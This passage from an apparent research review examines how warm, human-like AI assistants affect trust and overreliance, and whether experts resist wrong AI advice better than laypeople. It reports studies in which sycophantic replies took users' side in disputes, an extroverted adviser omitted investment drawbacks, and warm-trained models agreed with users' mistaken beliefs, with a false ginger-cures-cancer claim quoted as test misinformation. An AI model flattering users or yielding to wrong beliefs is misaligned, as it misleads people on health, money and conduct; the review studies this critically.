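| Some people see humans everywhere and trust readily | Both versions earn the same trust, and the tendency measured in advance predicts both ratings |
| Trust colours the impression | Better advice makes the adviser seem more human-like, even with the same presentation |
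| Shared method or a taste for high numbers | Human-likeness predicts trust ratings less well when questions are reversed, and does not predict whether people follow advice |

The experiment would need a much stronger change in presentation than David's. Varying the assistant's warmth in Kadambi and colleagues' experiment changed perceived human-likeness by 1.31 points. If each point really adds 0.218 points of cognitive trust, as in the David data, a change of that size would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference in trust with about 150 people per version.

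Perceived risk is much harder to study. In the David data, a one-point difference in human-likeness was associated overall with a difference of only 0.084 points in perceived risk, so the same experiment would need about 3,300 people per version to detect an effect of that size.

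## Whether friendlier assistants get wrong advice accepted

Safety researchers worry that people will trust an assistant more even when its advice is wrong, which is when extra trust can do harm. Akbulut and colleagues do not object to trust that matches a system's real ability, but they think it less appropriate for developers to encourage trust based on a feeling of closeness. They fear that users who trust an assistant's emotional and interpersonal abilities will act on its inaccurate suggestions, and say this could do real harm when the advice is medical, legal or financial.

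The concern is that a human-like manner leads users to credit the assistant with understanding or goodwill it lacks, trust it more than its record justifies, and follow advice they would otherwise have questioned. Most experiments on trust don't test that last step. To test it, researchers have to vary the assistant's manner at random, give some wrong advice and record whether people accept it. They should also include correct advice, to tell whether a human-like manner makes people follow all advice more readily or makes them worse at spotting errors.

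The amount of wrong advice that users follow is the product of two shares:

wrong advice followed = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that users follow

If an assistant is wrong 10 times in 100 and users follow half of the wrong advice, they follow 5 wrong recommendations. A friendlier manner could raise that number to 6 by persuading them to follow 60% of the wrong advice. The number could also rise to 10 with users still following half, if making the assistant friendlier made it wrong 20 times in 100. An experiment that gives everyone the same advice can detect only the effect on persuasion.

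### False health claims in a conversational tone

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar gave 477 people false health information from an AI assistant that was either highly conversational or much less so. McVerry (2026) describes the procedure in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*. The researchers told participants that they were helping to test a new health assistant. Each participant submitted one question from a prepared list, read the answer and rated the chatbot's credibility. One false claim was that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy.

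Participants who used the more conversational version found the false information more credible. Liao and Sundar explain this by a "negative machine heuristic", the belief that machines are mechanical and cannot make subjective judgements or detect emotions. A conversational manner seems to weaken that belief. It could also weaken the machine heuristic, which favours machines, and the effect on trust would then depend on which belief the user held more strongly. For health advice, at least in this experiment, weakening the negative belief seems to have mattered more.

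The assistant may also have persuaded people for a reason unrelated to seeming human. Sundar points out that a conversational answer is so specific to the user's question that it seems tailored to her. A printed leaflet that addressed her exact symptoms might have some of the same effect.

The experiment was about misinformation, so it cannot show whether the conversational tone made people worse at telling true claims from false ones. A tone that raised the credibility of all claims by the same amount would produce the same result. McVerry reports the direction of the effect but not its size.

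The other half of the experiment tested whether a chance to check the answer would reduce misplaced trust. Liao and Sundar randomly assigned participants to one of four versions:

- no way to verify the answer
- a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect
- a verification button that participants had to click before they could continue
- a verification button that they could click if they wanted to

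Some participants could click a button to see whether evidence supported the answer, and nearly half of them did. The warning icon alone did not reduce trust, which fell only among participants who clicked.

The optional button is a weak test of the effect of verification, because people who already doubted the ginger claim were probably more likely to click it. The compulsory button avoids this problem because people were randomly assigned to that group and all of them had to click. Even so, it is unsurprising that people trust a claim less after learning that the evidence does not support it. Getting them to check the evidence is harder, and about half of the people with the optional button did not click it.

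### Wrong answers that users could check

Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, come closer to the ideal test because they included right answers and recorded what people did. They gave 199 participants six difficult factual questions, such as which country has the most forest per person, with a chatbot's answer already on the screen. The chatbot got three right and three wrong, and the researchers varied at random which ones it got wrong. Participants could search the web or ask another AI, and a browser extension recorded the pages they opened.

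Half of the design varied the chatbot's tone. The warm chatbot gave the same answers as the neutral one, but opened with "Amazing question!", added emojis and emotional words, and closed with a friendly offer to explore the topic further. The table shows how this affected agreement with the chatbot. Its last column applies the published estimates to a person who would agree with the neutral chatbot half the time.

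| The chatbot's answer | Effect of warmth on the log-odds of agreeing | p-value | Chance of agreeing with the warm chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0.72 | 0.030 | 67% |
| Right | 0.66 | 0.057 | 66% |

Yazan and colleagues' estimates suggest that people agreed more with the warm chatbot whether its answers were right or wrong. The two effects are almost the same size, but only the one for wrong answers happened to pass the conventional threshold for statistical significance. The researchers conclude more narrowly that warmth leads to overreliance by increasing agreement with wrong answers.

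Suppose an assistant gives the right answer 90 times in 100, and warmth raises agreement as in the table. Out of those 100 answers, its user would accept about 14 more right ones and about 2 more wrong ones. That could be worthwhile for trivia but not for drug doses, and it would not be worthwhile if the user could have found the right answers herself.

Warmth also had no significant effect on how often participants' final answers were correct, even when the chatbot was wrong (p = 0.347). Each question had four options, so a person who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer could still choose another wrong one. Some of the extra agreement may have come from people who would have been wrong anyway.

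The estimates are probably less certain than their p-values suggest. The analysis controls for several ratings that participants gave after seeing the warm or neutral answers, including their trust in chatbots and how hard they thought each question was for the chatbot. If warmth increased trust in chatbots, the analysis would leave out any effect warmth had through that trust. Participants also saw only a modest difference in warmth between the versions, rating the neutral chatbot 4.78 out of 7 and the warm one 5.66.

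The chatbot's warmth had no detectable effect on whether people checked its answers on ordinary websites, although the experiment could have missed a fairly large one. Checking depended mainly on the person, with 82 participants consulting websites for all six questions and 63 for none. If warmth does increase agreement, it may change how people judge an answer more than whether they look for a second opinion.

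Participants who said they were more familiar with a topic agreed more with the chatbot's wrong answers about it (p = 0.008) and were correct less often. This counts against the idea that people who feel knowledgeable are harder to mislead. But participants rated their familiarity after seeing the chatbot's answer, and a confident wrong answer may make a topic feel familiar.

By contrast, Chen and colleagues' video describing assistants as companions had no detectable effect on agreement with Theta. But Theta behaved the same way with every participant, and an assistant that is warm in every reply may have more influence than a video.

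### A friendly tone and a flattering message

Friendly assistants are often *sycophantic*, meaning they agree with or flatter users too much. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may be more convincing from a human-like assistant than from, say, a recommender system that keeps showing people what they already believe. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment that separates the friendly tone from the flattering message.

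The researchers asked 804 people to imagine themselves in one of four personal disputes, based on posts in a Reddit forum whose users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. Each participant then read an AI reply that either took their side or told them they were at fault. Whichever side it took, the reply was either neutral and machine-like or warm and human-like. To make the friendly replies, the researchers had OpenAI's GPT-4o rewrite each message in the tone of a close friend, with phrases such as "Hey there", while keeping the content the same (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, an earlier version of the same paper).

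When the AI took people's side, they rated themselves about two points more "in the right" on a seven-point scale and were about 1.4 points less willing to apologise, make amends or change their behaviour. The friendly tone had no significant effect on either rating, and it did not make the flattering message more persuasive.

This is fairly strong evidence against a large effect of tone. The estimate for the message is uncertain by about 0.3 points either way, and the estimate for tone should be about as precise, since the design is symmetric between the two. The study could have missed an effect of 0.2 points, but not one close to the size of the flattery effect.

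According to the 2025 version, the friendly tone raised moral trust (belief in the AI's integrity and goodwill) by about 0.4 points when the AI told people they were wrong, but not when it took their side. Perhaps a kind manner makes criticism seem well meant, while flattery already seems kind enough. The 2026 version also reports that this effect depended on the message, but the coefficient it gives (−0.57) is the one the earlier version gave for willingness to use the AI again. One version may contain a copying error.

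In a companion experiment with 801 people, Cheng and colleagues kept the neutral replies and told participants that they came either from an AI or from another person. This is about as strong as a human-like description can get. Participants who believed a person had written the reply rated it 1.09 points higher on moral trust and 0.56 points higher on trust in its capability, but the label did not significantly affect how much the reply changed their view of the dispute.

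The same experiment suggests that a plain, machine-like assistant may not be safer. Flattery had a stronger effect on participants who thought the adviser was objective. The researchers measured this impression rather than assigning it, so other differences between participants may explain the result. But if seeming objective does strengthen the effect, a company that made its assistant seem more objective by removing small talk might also make its sycophantic advice more persuasive.

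These experiments concern moral judgements, which have no definitive correct answers. Cheng and colleagues use the verdict of Reddit users as the standard, which is reasonable for testing whether an AI can move people away from a common view. But a person who was not at fault in a quarrel may know that better than any forum does, so the effect could be different for a wrong drug dose or a misleading claim about a fund.

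### When the persona changes the advice

Companies usually make an assistant friendlier by instructing the model to have a certain personality, which leads it to write different answers, rather than by rewriting finished ones. In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested two such personalities in a financial adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model.

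The researchers recruited 64 people at a university and assigned 32 to this comparison, of whom 31 remained after exclusions. Each participant played an investor with given preferences, such as a cautious person who wants regular dividends. They discussed four companies with one adviser and ranked them by how much they wanted to invest, then did the same with the other adviser and a new set of preferences. The researchers compared these rankings with a correct one based on a financial expert's judgment of how well each company suited each investor. In the table, a match of 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 is the average result of guessing. The other ratings are out of 7.

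| Measure | Extroverted adviser | Conscientious adviser | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match with the expert's ranking | 0.12 | 0.26 | – |
| Willingness to use the adviser | 5.46 | 4.89 | 0.005 |
| Emotional trust | 5.15 | 5.04 | 0.600 |
| Trust in its competence | 6.08 | 5.96 | 0.538 |

Takayanagi and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the extroverted adviser more even though it gave worse advice. Participants were clearly more willing to use it, but the evidence on trust is weaker, because emotional trust differed significantly only among participants whose preferences both advisers had recorded well enough (5.24 against 4.71, p = 0.034).

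The evidence that participants made worse decisions with the extroverted adviser is weaker still. With only four companies, rankings vary a lot by chance. The average matches for the two advisers differed by 0.14, and with about 30 rankings each, they would typically differ by about 0.15 if participants had ranked the companies at random.

What the advisers wrote gives a better reason to think that the advice was worse. The extroverted adviser used more positive words and fewer negative and uncertain ones (p < 0.01 for each). The researchers also read the conversations and found that the extroverted adviser dwelt on an investment's attractions and overlooked serious drawbacks, while the conscientious adviser was more balanced.

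The experiment cannot isolate the effect of a friendly manner because the instructions changed both the adviser's tone and the content of its advice. Participants may have preferred the extroverted adviser because it was cheerful or because it had good news about the shares. The researchers also instructed the extroverted adviser to be agreeable and open but low in conscientiousness and neuroticism, and gave the conscientious adviser the opposite traits. Low conscientiousness is an obvious reason for the extroverted adviser to leave out drawbacks.

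This kind of confounding is a particular problem for research on perceived risk. An investor who never hears that a company has large debts will probably think its shares less risky, even if the adviser is called bot#156 and writes in a dry, formal style. To separate manner from content, the researchers could have had one adviser write the advice and then changed only its tone, as Yazan and colleagues did.

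For a bank's customers, though, the distinction between an adviser's manner and its omissions may not matter. If the bank asks for an extroverted adviser and gets one that also omits drawbacks, customers get both. The experiment is therefore more useful as a warning about personality instructions than as evidence about how people respond to warmth.

### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, measured whether making a model friendlier makes it wrong more often. They had GPT-4o rewrite the 3,667 ChatGPT replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, and instructed it to preserve the meaning and facts. They then trained Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o on the rewritten replies.

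The training replies had more empathy, informal language and validation of the user's feelings, but they were supposed to contain the same information as before. If this training changed only the models' style, the warm models should have been as accurate as the originals. The researchers tested this with questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

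The warm models made more mistakes on all four sets of questions. Their error rates rose by 8.6 percentage points for medicine, 8.4 for common misconceptions, 5.4 for conspiracy theories and 4.9 for general knowledge. After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, the researchers estimate an average increase of 7.43 points. The abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is above all these averages and can describe only some combinations of model, question and context.

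The gap was larger when users expressed sadness or a mistaken opinion along with their question. For example, a user might say she was feeling down and thought the Earth was flat.

| What the user added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| An expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| Admiration for the model or deference to it | 5.2 |
| A wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
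| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The last two rows come from a separate analysis, in which the gap for plain questions was 6.8 points. The pattern suggests that the warm models had learned to avoid contradicting people, especially unhappy ones. The researchers did not test finance, but if the pattern holds there, the user most at risk would be someone who is upset about a recent loss and proposes a bad plan to win the money back.

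Any extra training can make a model less accurate, so Ibrahim and colleagues tested whether warmth itself caused the errors. They trained three of the models on the same conversations, with the replies rewritten in a cold style that was direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so the training procedure alone cannot explain the warm models' errors. However, the styles differ in more than warmth, and the directness of the cold replies may have improved accuracy.

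The warm models had not simply become less capable. On standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, four of the five did about as well as before, while the smallest, Llama-8b, got noticeably worse on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often as the originals. A company that relied on such tests would probably have missed the problem. Shorter answers also explain little of the problem, since adjusting for length reduced the average increase only from 7.43 to 6.99 points.

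Instructing a model to be warm, without further training, also reduced accuracy in some cases, but the effects were smaller and less consistent. That makes it more plausible that the personality instructions in the financial-adviser study affected the quality of the advice.

No users took part in these tests, so they measure actual risk, not perceived risk. They are still relevant to overreliance because users can accept more wrong advice without trusting the assistant more. Suppose the original model is wrong 10% of the time and users follow half of its wrong advice. They would then follow 5 wrong recommendations in every 100. If the error rate rose by 7.4 points, they would follow nearly 9. To keep the number at 5, they would have to cut the share of wrong advice they follow from 50% to about 29%, and a warmer manner gives them no obvious reason to do so.

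The five models date from 2024, and companies now use more elaborate training than the study did. Ibrahim and colleagues say they do not know how large the trade-off between warmth and accuracy is in commercial products. They think training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the replies of skilled therapists, might preserve accuracy, but they did not test this. Their results show that warmth can reduce accuracy when developers do nothing to prevent it, but not that warm models must be inaccurate.

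### Ratings, intentions and behaviour

The experiments with human participants differ in whether they measured belief, intention or action. A woman with cancer could find the false ginger claim fairly credible, intend to ask her doctor about it and then follow the doctor's advice. Her credibility rating would suggest that the claim had partly persuaded her, even though it hadn't changed her treatment.

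| Comparison | Credibility or trust | Stated intention or judgement | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| More or less conversational assistant (Liao and Sundar) | False claims more credible | – | – |
| Warm or neutral chatbot (Yazan and colleagues) | – | – | More agreement with wrong answers; similar for right ones |
| Friendly or neutral reply (Cheng and colleagues) | Effect on moral trust depended on the message | No detectable effect | – |
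| Reply from a supposed person or an AI (Cheng and colleagues) | Higher for the person | No detectable effect | – |
| Extroverted or conscientious adviser (Takayanagi and colleagues) | Emotional trust higher in a subgroup | More willing to use the extroverted adviser | Rankings slightly worse, possibly by chance |

Akbulut and colleagues warn that questionnaires can miss overreliance that users are unaware of, and recommend tests that resemble real decisions. Questionnaires can also overstate reliance. Cheng and colleagues' participants trusted a supposed human more but were not more influenced by it. Similarly, people in Colombatto and colleagues' study who saw ChatGPT as conscious trusted it more but did not follow its advice more. Liao and Sundar's result may therefore overstate or understate how many people would act on a false health claim.

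Behaviour in an experiment does not always predict behaviour outside it. A wrong answer in a quiz about forests has no consequences for the participant, and a poor ranking of shares for an imaginary investor has few. Researchers have occasionally used real money, as in a trust game that compared people in different countries. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) describes another approach, a laboratory study in which researchers planted plausible misinformation in a chatbot's answers and measured how much of it ended up in, or influenced, the participants' finished work. Repeating this study with a warm and a neutral chatbot would test whether people accept more wrong advice from the warm one, on a task that people do at work.

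Of the outcomes in the table, credibility is closest to perceived risk, but it leaves out the harm an error would do. If a conversational tone raises a patient's estimate of the chance that ginger works from 5% to 15%, she can still think giving up chemotherapy would be reckless.

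## How experts and laypeople differ in judging AI advice

An oncologist would reject the claim that ginger treats cancer better than chemotherapy, however warmly a chatbot phrased it, but most wrong advice is harder to spot. Professionals might see more risk in AI advice than laypeople do, follow it less, or respond differently to an assistant's name, photo and friendly tone.

These differences can occur separately. A financial analyst might see more risk than a layperson does but rate advice from David and bot#156 as equally risky, or she might see more risk and follow the advice anyway because she is short of time. Most comparisons of experts and laypeople measure perceived risk or reliance without varying how human-like the assistant seems, so they can't show whether expertise reverses the effect of human-likeness.

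### Who sees more risk

In *The Influence of Medical and AI Knowledge on Risk and Benefit Perceptions*, Said, Schumacher and Huff asked 750 people about medical uses of AI. The participants were 544 laypeople, 66 medical experts, 129 current or former students of AI and 11 AI experts. People with medical expertise saw more risk, while people who knew more about AI saw less risk and more benefit.

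*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) compared 119 academic AI experts with 1,100 members of the German public. Each participant rated 15 of 71 possible developments, such as "AI creates many jobs". On a scale from −100 to +100, the experts rated the personal risk at 19 on average, and the public rated it at 35.

Medical experts see more risk than other people, and AI experts see less. These results are compatible because medical experts know the subject of the advice, while AI experts know the technology. Medical experts are the closer comparison for the question about David.

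Neither study measured the perceived risk of following a particular piece of advice. Besides knowing more about AI, the experts were younger than the public (median age 36.5 versus 51) and more likely to be men (78% versus 48%). They also work in the field, which may be a cause or a result of their optimism about it.

The affect heuristic predicts that people who judge AI by a general feeling will see either high benefits and low risks or the reverse. Perceived risk and perceived benefit had a correlation of −0.64 among the public but only −0.30 among the AI experts, which suggests that the experts judged the two more separately. If financial experts do the same with an adviser, liking David should still reassure them, but less than it reassures a novice.

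Experts can also see more risk than laypeople do without being alarmed. In *Attitude and perception toward artificial intelligence among German physicians* (2026), a survey of doctors with experience of intensive care, 81% had a positive view of AI in medicine. The doctors' average agreement that AI poses a risk to patients was 2.8 out of 5, slightly below the middle of the scale.

### Wrong advice and years of experience

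Radiology suits studies of reliance on AI because researchers can compare a doctor's reading of a scan with a known answer. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), the first ten suggestions were all correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

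A smaller study from 2025, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine readers look for aneurysms, or bulges in arteries, in brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there. The table shows how readers in both studies did, by level of experience.

| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was right | Mammograms rated correctly when the AI was wrong | Scans rated unremarkable without AI | The same scans with a false AI finding |
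|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60% | 47% |
| A lot | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63% | 63% |

In both studies, the most experienced readers resisted wrong advice best. With mammograms, experience clearly weakened the effect of wrong advice but did not remove it, since even very experienced radiologists rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the AI was wrong. Dratsch said in the Radiological Society of North America's *AI bias may impair accuracy* that this surprised the researchers. With brain scans, the false findings seem to have had no effect on the most experienced readers, but each percentage in those two columns comes from only 30 readings.

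In *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) gave a larger group of doctors, 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine, eight chest X-rays with suggested diagnoses, six right and two wrong. Human experts had prepared all the diagnoses, but the researchers told half of the doctors that the advice came from an AI system and the other half that it came from an experienced radiologist.

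Among the radiologists, 28% rejected both wrong suggestions and 28% got both of those cases wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% got both wrong. Labeling the advice as coming from an AI rather than a colleague made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy in either group, so the doctors did not follow the supposed AI any less.

Gaube and colleagues call the doctors who got both cases wrong "susceptible", but some may not have been following the advice. An emergency doctor who would have missed a broken rib on her own will also miss it when the advice is wrong. Radiologists may therefore have done better partly because they read X-rays better, and only partly because they are harder to mislead.

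Average accuracy is a poor measure of how easily advice influences each group, because radiologists are better at reading X-rays and so had more accuracy to lose. Radiologists did 40% better with right advice than with wrong advice, and the other doctors did 38% better, but these similar figures don't show that the two groups are equally easy to influence. A fairer comparison would record each doctor's diagnosis without advice, then count how often the doctor abandons a correct diagnosis after seeing the advice.

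The benefit of good advice can also be harder to detect in highly skilled people. In the 2023 study *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*, radiologists were already so accurate in most cases that correct advice could improve their results only slightly. The study recruited 106 radiologists and 117 other doctors, fewer than the planned 128 of each, so it could have missed small differences between the groups.

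### Experts who ignore good advice

Experts who follow less wrong advice may simply follow less advice of any kind. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) compared 70 professionals in US national security with 301 laypeople recruited online. Everyone estimated a person's weight from a photograph and made three forecasts, about Tesla's sales, sanctions for a cyberattack and Brexit. They then received advice, supposedly from either other people or an algorithm, and could change their answers. The measure was how far they moved towards the advice:

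weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) ÷ (advice − first answer)

Suppose a participant first estimated a 60% chance that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, then received advice that the chance was 20%. If she changed her estimate to 48%, she gave the advice a weight of 0.3, because she moved 12 of the 40 points between her first estimate and the advice. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

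Laypeople gave more weight to the algorithm than to other people. The professionals gave little weight to either, less than the 0.3 typical in research on advice. Their average included the weight estimate and the Tesla forecast, where they had no special knowledge. Their disregard for advice therefore looks more like a habit of trusting their own judgement than expertise in spotting bad advice.

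It also seems to have made their forecasts less accurate. Logg and colleagues scored each forecast from 0 (perfect) to 2 (as wrong as possible). Tesla delivered 76,230 cars, so a forecast of 60% would score 0.72, the revised 48% would score 0.46, and the advice scored 0.08. Across the three forecasts, laypeople who received the algorithm's advice were more accurate than professionals who received it.

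The evidence that the professionals discounted advice is much stronger than the evidence that they were wrong to do so, because only three forecasts show how good the advice was. One piece of advice put the chance of sanctions at 12%, and sanctions were imposed two days before the deadline. If Tesla had sold about 4,000 more cars, the advice on its sales would have had a worse score, 1.28 instead of 0.08, and ignoring that advice would have looked wise.

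Experts in other fields show similar caution. Logg and colleagues cite an experiment in which experienced lawyers gave less weight to advice about a verdict than law students did. In an online experiment reported in *The Role of Domain Expertise in Trusting and Following Explainable AI*, Bayer, Gimpel and Markgraf (2022) found that people who knew more about the subject trusted an AI decision aid less. They suggest that explanations are vital for expert users and may be overrated for novices.

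Lower trust is an improvement only if the person trusted the system too much before. Spillner (2026) describes the goal as trusting AI advice when it is correct and resisting it when it is wrong. Suppose a doctor diagnoses 70 of 100 patients correctly on her own, and an AI system diagnoses 90 correctly. If she ignores the system, she never follows a wrong recommendation, but she misdiagnoses 30 patients. If she always follows it, she follows 10 wrong recommendations but misdiagnoses only those 10 patients. If an experiment measured only how often people follow wrong advice, she would score better by ignoring the system.

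A trial with doctors shows a loss of this kind. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly gave 50 physicians either a language model and their usual resources or the usual resources alone. According to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, the median score was 76% for doctors with the model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

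The doctors therefore gained little from a tool that outperformed them. They may have distrusted its answers or asked it poor questions. However, *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) cites a later trial in which the same model modestly improved doctors' performance.

### Explanations from a language model

The advice in the older radiology studies was usually a short label or diagnosis. A language model can add a fluent explanation, which might persuade people who can't check the reasoning. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this with 623 laypeople and 153 primary care physicians. The laypeople judged whether a mole was harmless or a melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer). The physicians had the harder task of naming a skin disease from a photograph.

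Everyone saw an AI system's prediction for each of 12 images. The researchers randomly assigned participants to see the prediction alone or with a heat map of the important areas, similar images, or an explanation written by OpenAI's GPT-4V. The table shows how the prediction changed laypeople's accuracy, in percentage points.

| What laypeople saw | When the AI was right | When the AI was wrong |
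|---|---|---|
| Prediction alone | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

The written explanation made laypeople more likely to go along with the AI in both cases, much as a warm tone seems to have done in Yazan and colleagues' quiz. Whether that helped them depended on how often the AI was right. It was right for 10 of the 12 images, so the average gain with the written explanation was:

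(10 ÷ 12) × 13.4 − (2 ÷ 12) × 21.1 ≈ 7.7 points

The same calculation for the prediction alone gives 4.7 points. If the effects in the table stayed the same, the written explanation would be worse than no explanation once the AI was right less than about 58% of the time.

The AI's wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that the physicians' knowledge protected them. In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, Xu explains that a clinician already has a diagnosis in mind and checks the AI against it, whereas a layperson uses the explanation to form an opinion.

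The numbers are weaker evidence for this than they seem. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so wrong advice could not lower their accuracy by much even if they always followed it. They could also choose from hundreds of diseases, so a physician could follow bad advice without becoming less accurate, by replacing her own wrong diagnosis with the AI's wrong one. Laypeople had only two options and were right 70% of the time without AI, so every switch to a wrong prediction lowered their accuracy.

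The researchers also tested 320 medical students on the physicians' images, so that both groups did the same task. They counted participants as deferential if they were correct only when the AI was. After statistical adjustment, the share of deferential participants was about 7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (p = 0.037). This is better evidence that experience helps, but it has the same flaw as the count of "susceptible" doctors in Gaube and colleagues' study, because a student who could not have recognised the disease without the AI also counts as deferential.

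The physicians were also susceptible, and more of them deferred to the AI when they saw its answer before giving their own, especially if it came with a written explanation. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, which marked the study's publication in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, describes this as a weak point in the protection that expertise gives.

Another trial found that wrong AI advice lowered the diagnostic scores of doctors who had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. After adjustment, these doctors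 scored 14 percentage points lower than the others (95% confidence interval about 8 to 20).

That average covers all six cases. If the errors didn't affect scores in the three cases with sound recommendations, they lowered scores by about 28 points in the other three. The trial shows that medical knowledge and some AI training are not enough to prevent overreliance, but it had no lay group, so it can't show whether doctors resist such errors better than their patients would.

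An expert can judge a case correctly and still act on wrong advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026), radiology residents read breast scans with misleading AI estimates of the patient's risk. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorized correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to fit the AI's estimate. A study that recorded only their assessment of the scan would have missed these errors.

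### Whether human-like cues affect experts differently

None of these studies tested human-like and machine-like versions of the same AI assistant on both experts and laypeople. The three closest studies varied something related to human-likeness and compared groups with different professional experience.

Gaube and colleagues varied whether advice appeared to come from a human radiologist or an AI. Radiologists rated its quality 0.53 points higher when they thought a human had given it (p = 0.001). The other doctors rated it 0.22 points higher, but this difference was not significant (p = 0.165). The researchers conclude that only the doctors with more expertise were averse to AI advice.

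But, as with the slopes in the David experiment, this contrast doesn't establish a difference between the groups. The two estimates differ by 0.31 points, with a standard error of about 0.22 based on the published standard errors, so the gap could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.16). The researchers would have needed roughly a thousand doctors, about four times as many as they had, for an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

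There is much stronger evidence that radiologists were better than the other doctors at telling good advice from bad, whatever they thought of AI. Radiologists rated wrong advice one point lower than right advice, while the other doctors rated it only 0.4 points lower. That gap is very unlikely to be due to chance.

In Logg and colleagues' experiment, laypeople preferred advice from the algorithm. Professionals reacted less to the source of the advice, and the difference between the groups was significant (p = 0.025). This would count as attenuation, though people who ignore nearly all advice have little room to prefer one adviser over another.

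Different groups responded more to a human source in the two experiments, and neither experiment showed a reversal. A human source is also an imperfect stand-in for a human-like machine. A radiologist may respect a colleague's opinion because she knows how colleagues train, but David's photograph doesn't give her that reason to respect its advice.

Xu and colleagues' written explanations are closer to a human-like manner of speaking. Laypeople's accuracy improved most with the written explanation, while physicians' improved least, by 17.7 points compared with 25.8 for the prediction alone. This is weak evidence that expertise reverses the effect, because the difference among physicians was not significant (p = 0.268) and the two groups had different tasks. The written explanation also gave reasons that the bare prediction lacked, so its effect may not have come from sounding human.

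The melanoma task would suit a better experiment, because both dermatologists and laypeople can attempt it. Researchers could give everyone the same advice and reasons, worded either warmly or neutrally, and make some of the advice wrong. Before revealing each correct answer, they could ask participants how risky it would be to act on the advice. If dermatologists saw more risk in the warm version and laypeople saw less, the reversal would be due to the assistant's manner.

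### When self-rated knowledge misleads

Without such an experiment, the evidence for a reversal depends heavily on people's ratings of their own financial knowledge, which partly reflect confidence.

Confidence alone could make expertise seem to reverse the effect. The next table shows four equally common kinds of imaginary investor. Their reaction to a more human-like adviser depends only on their confidence, perhaps because confident people resent an adviser who tries to charm them.

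| Real knowledge | Confidence | Self-rated knowledge (out of 7) | Change in perceived risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 2 | −0.2 |
| High | Low | 3 | −0.2 |
| Low | High | 5 | +0.1 |
| High | High | 6 | +0.1 |

A researcher who compared investors with high and low self-ratings would find a reversal, with a change of +0.1 in one group and −0.2 in the other. If the researcher compared them by test score instead, there would be no difference, because the average change is −0.05 for both the well informed and the badly informed.

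Confidence seems to affect how people treat advice. In another of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants preferred to base their bonus on an algorithm's estimate rather than another participant's, but only 66% chose the algorithm's estimate over their own. In the experiment with security professionals, people who said they were more certain what an algorithm is took less advice from both humans and algorithms. If their knowledge of algorithms were the reason, they should have discounted mainly the algorithm's advice.

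Studies of self-rated AI knowledge conflict. Said and colleagues found that people who said they knew more about AI saw less risk in its medical uses. Chen and Cui found that people who said they knew more were more averse to medical AI, while frequent users were less averse. They suggest in HealthExec's *Why do AI-savvy consumers harbor skepticism toward medical AI?* that some people overestimate their understanding of AI and underestimate what it can do.

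Self-ratings are not always misleading. In Said and colleagues' survey, both actual and self-reported medical expertise were associated with higher perceived risk. Self-ratings may be more reliable in medicine than in investing, because most people know whether they have trained as a doctor or nurse, whereas knowledge of investing has no such clear boundary.

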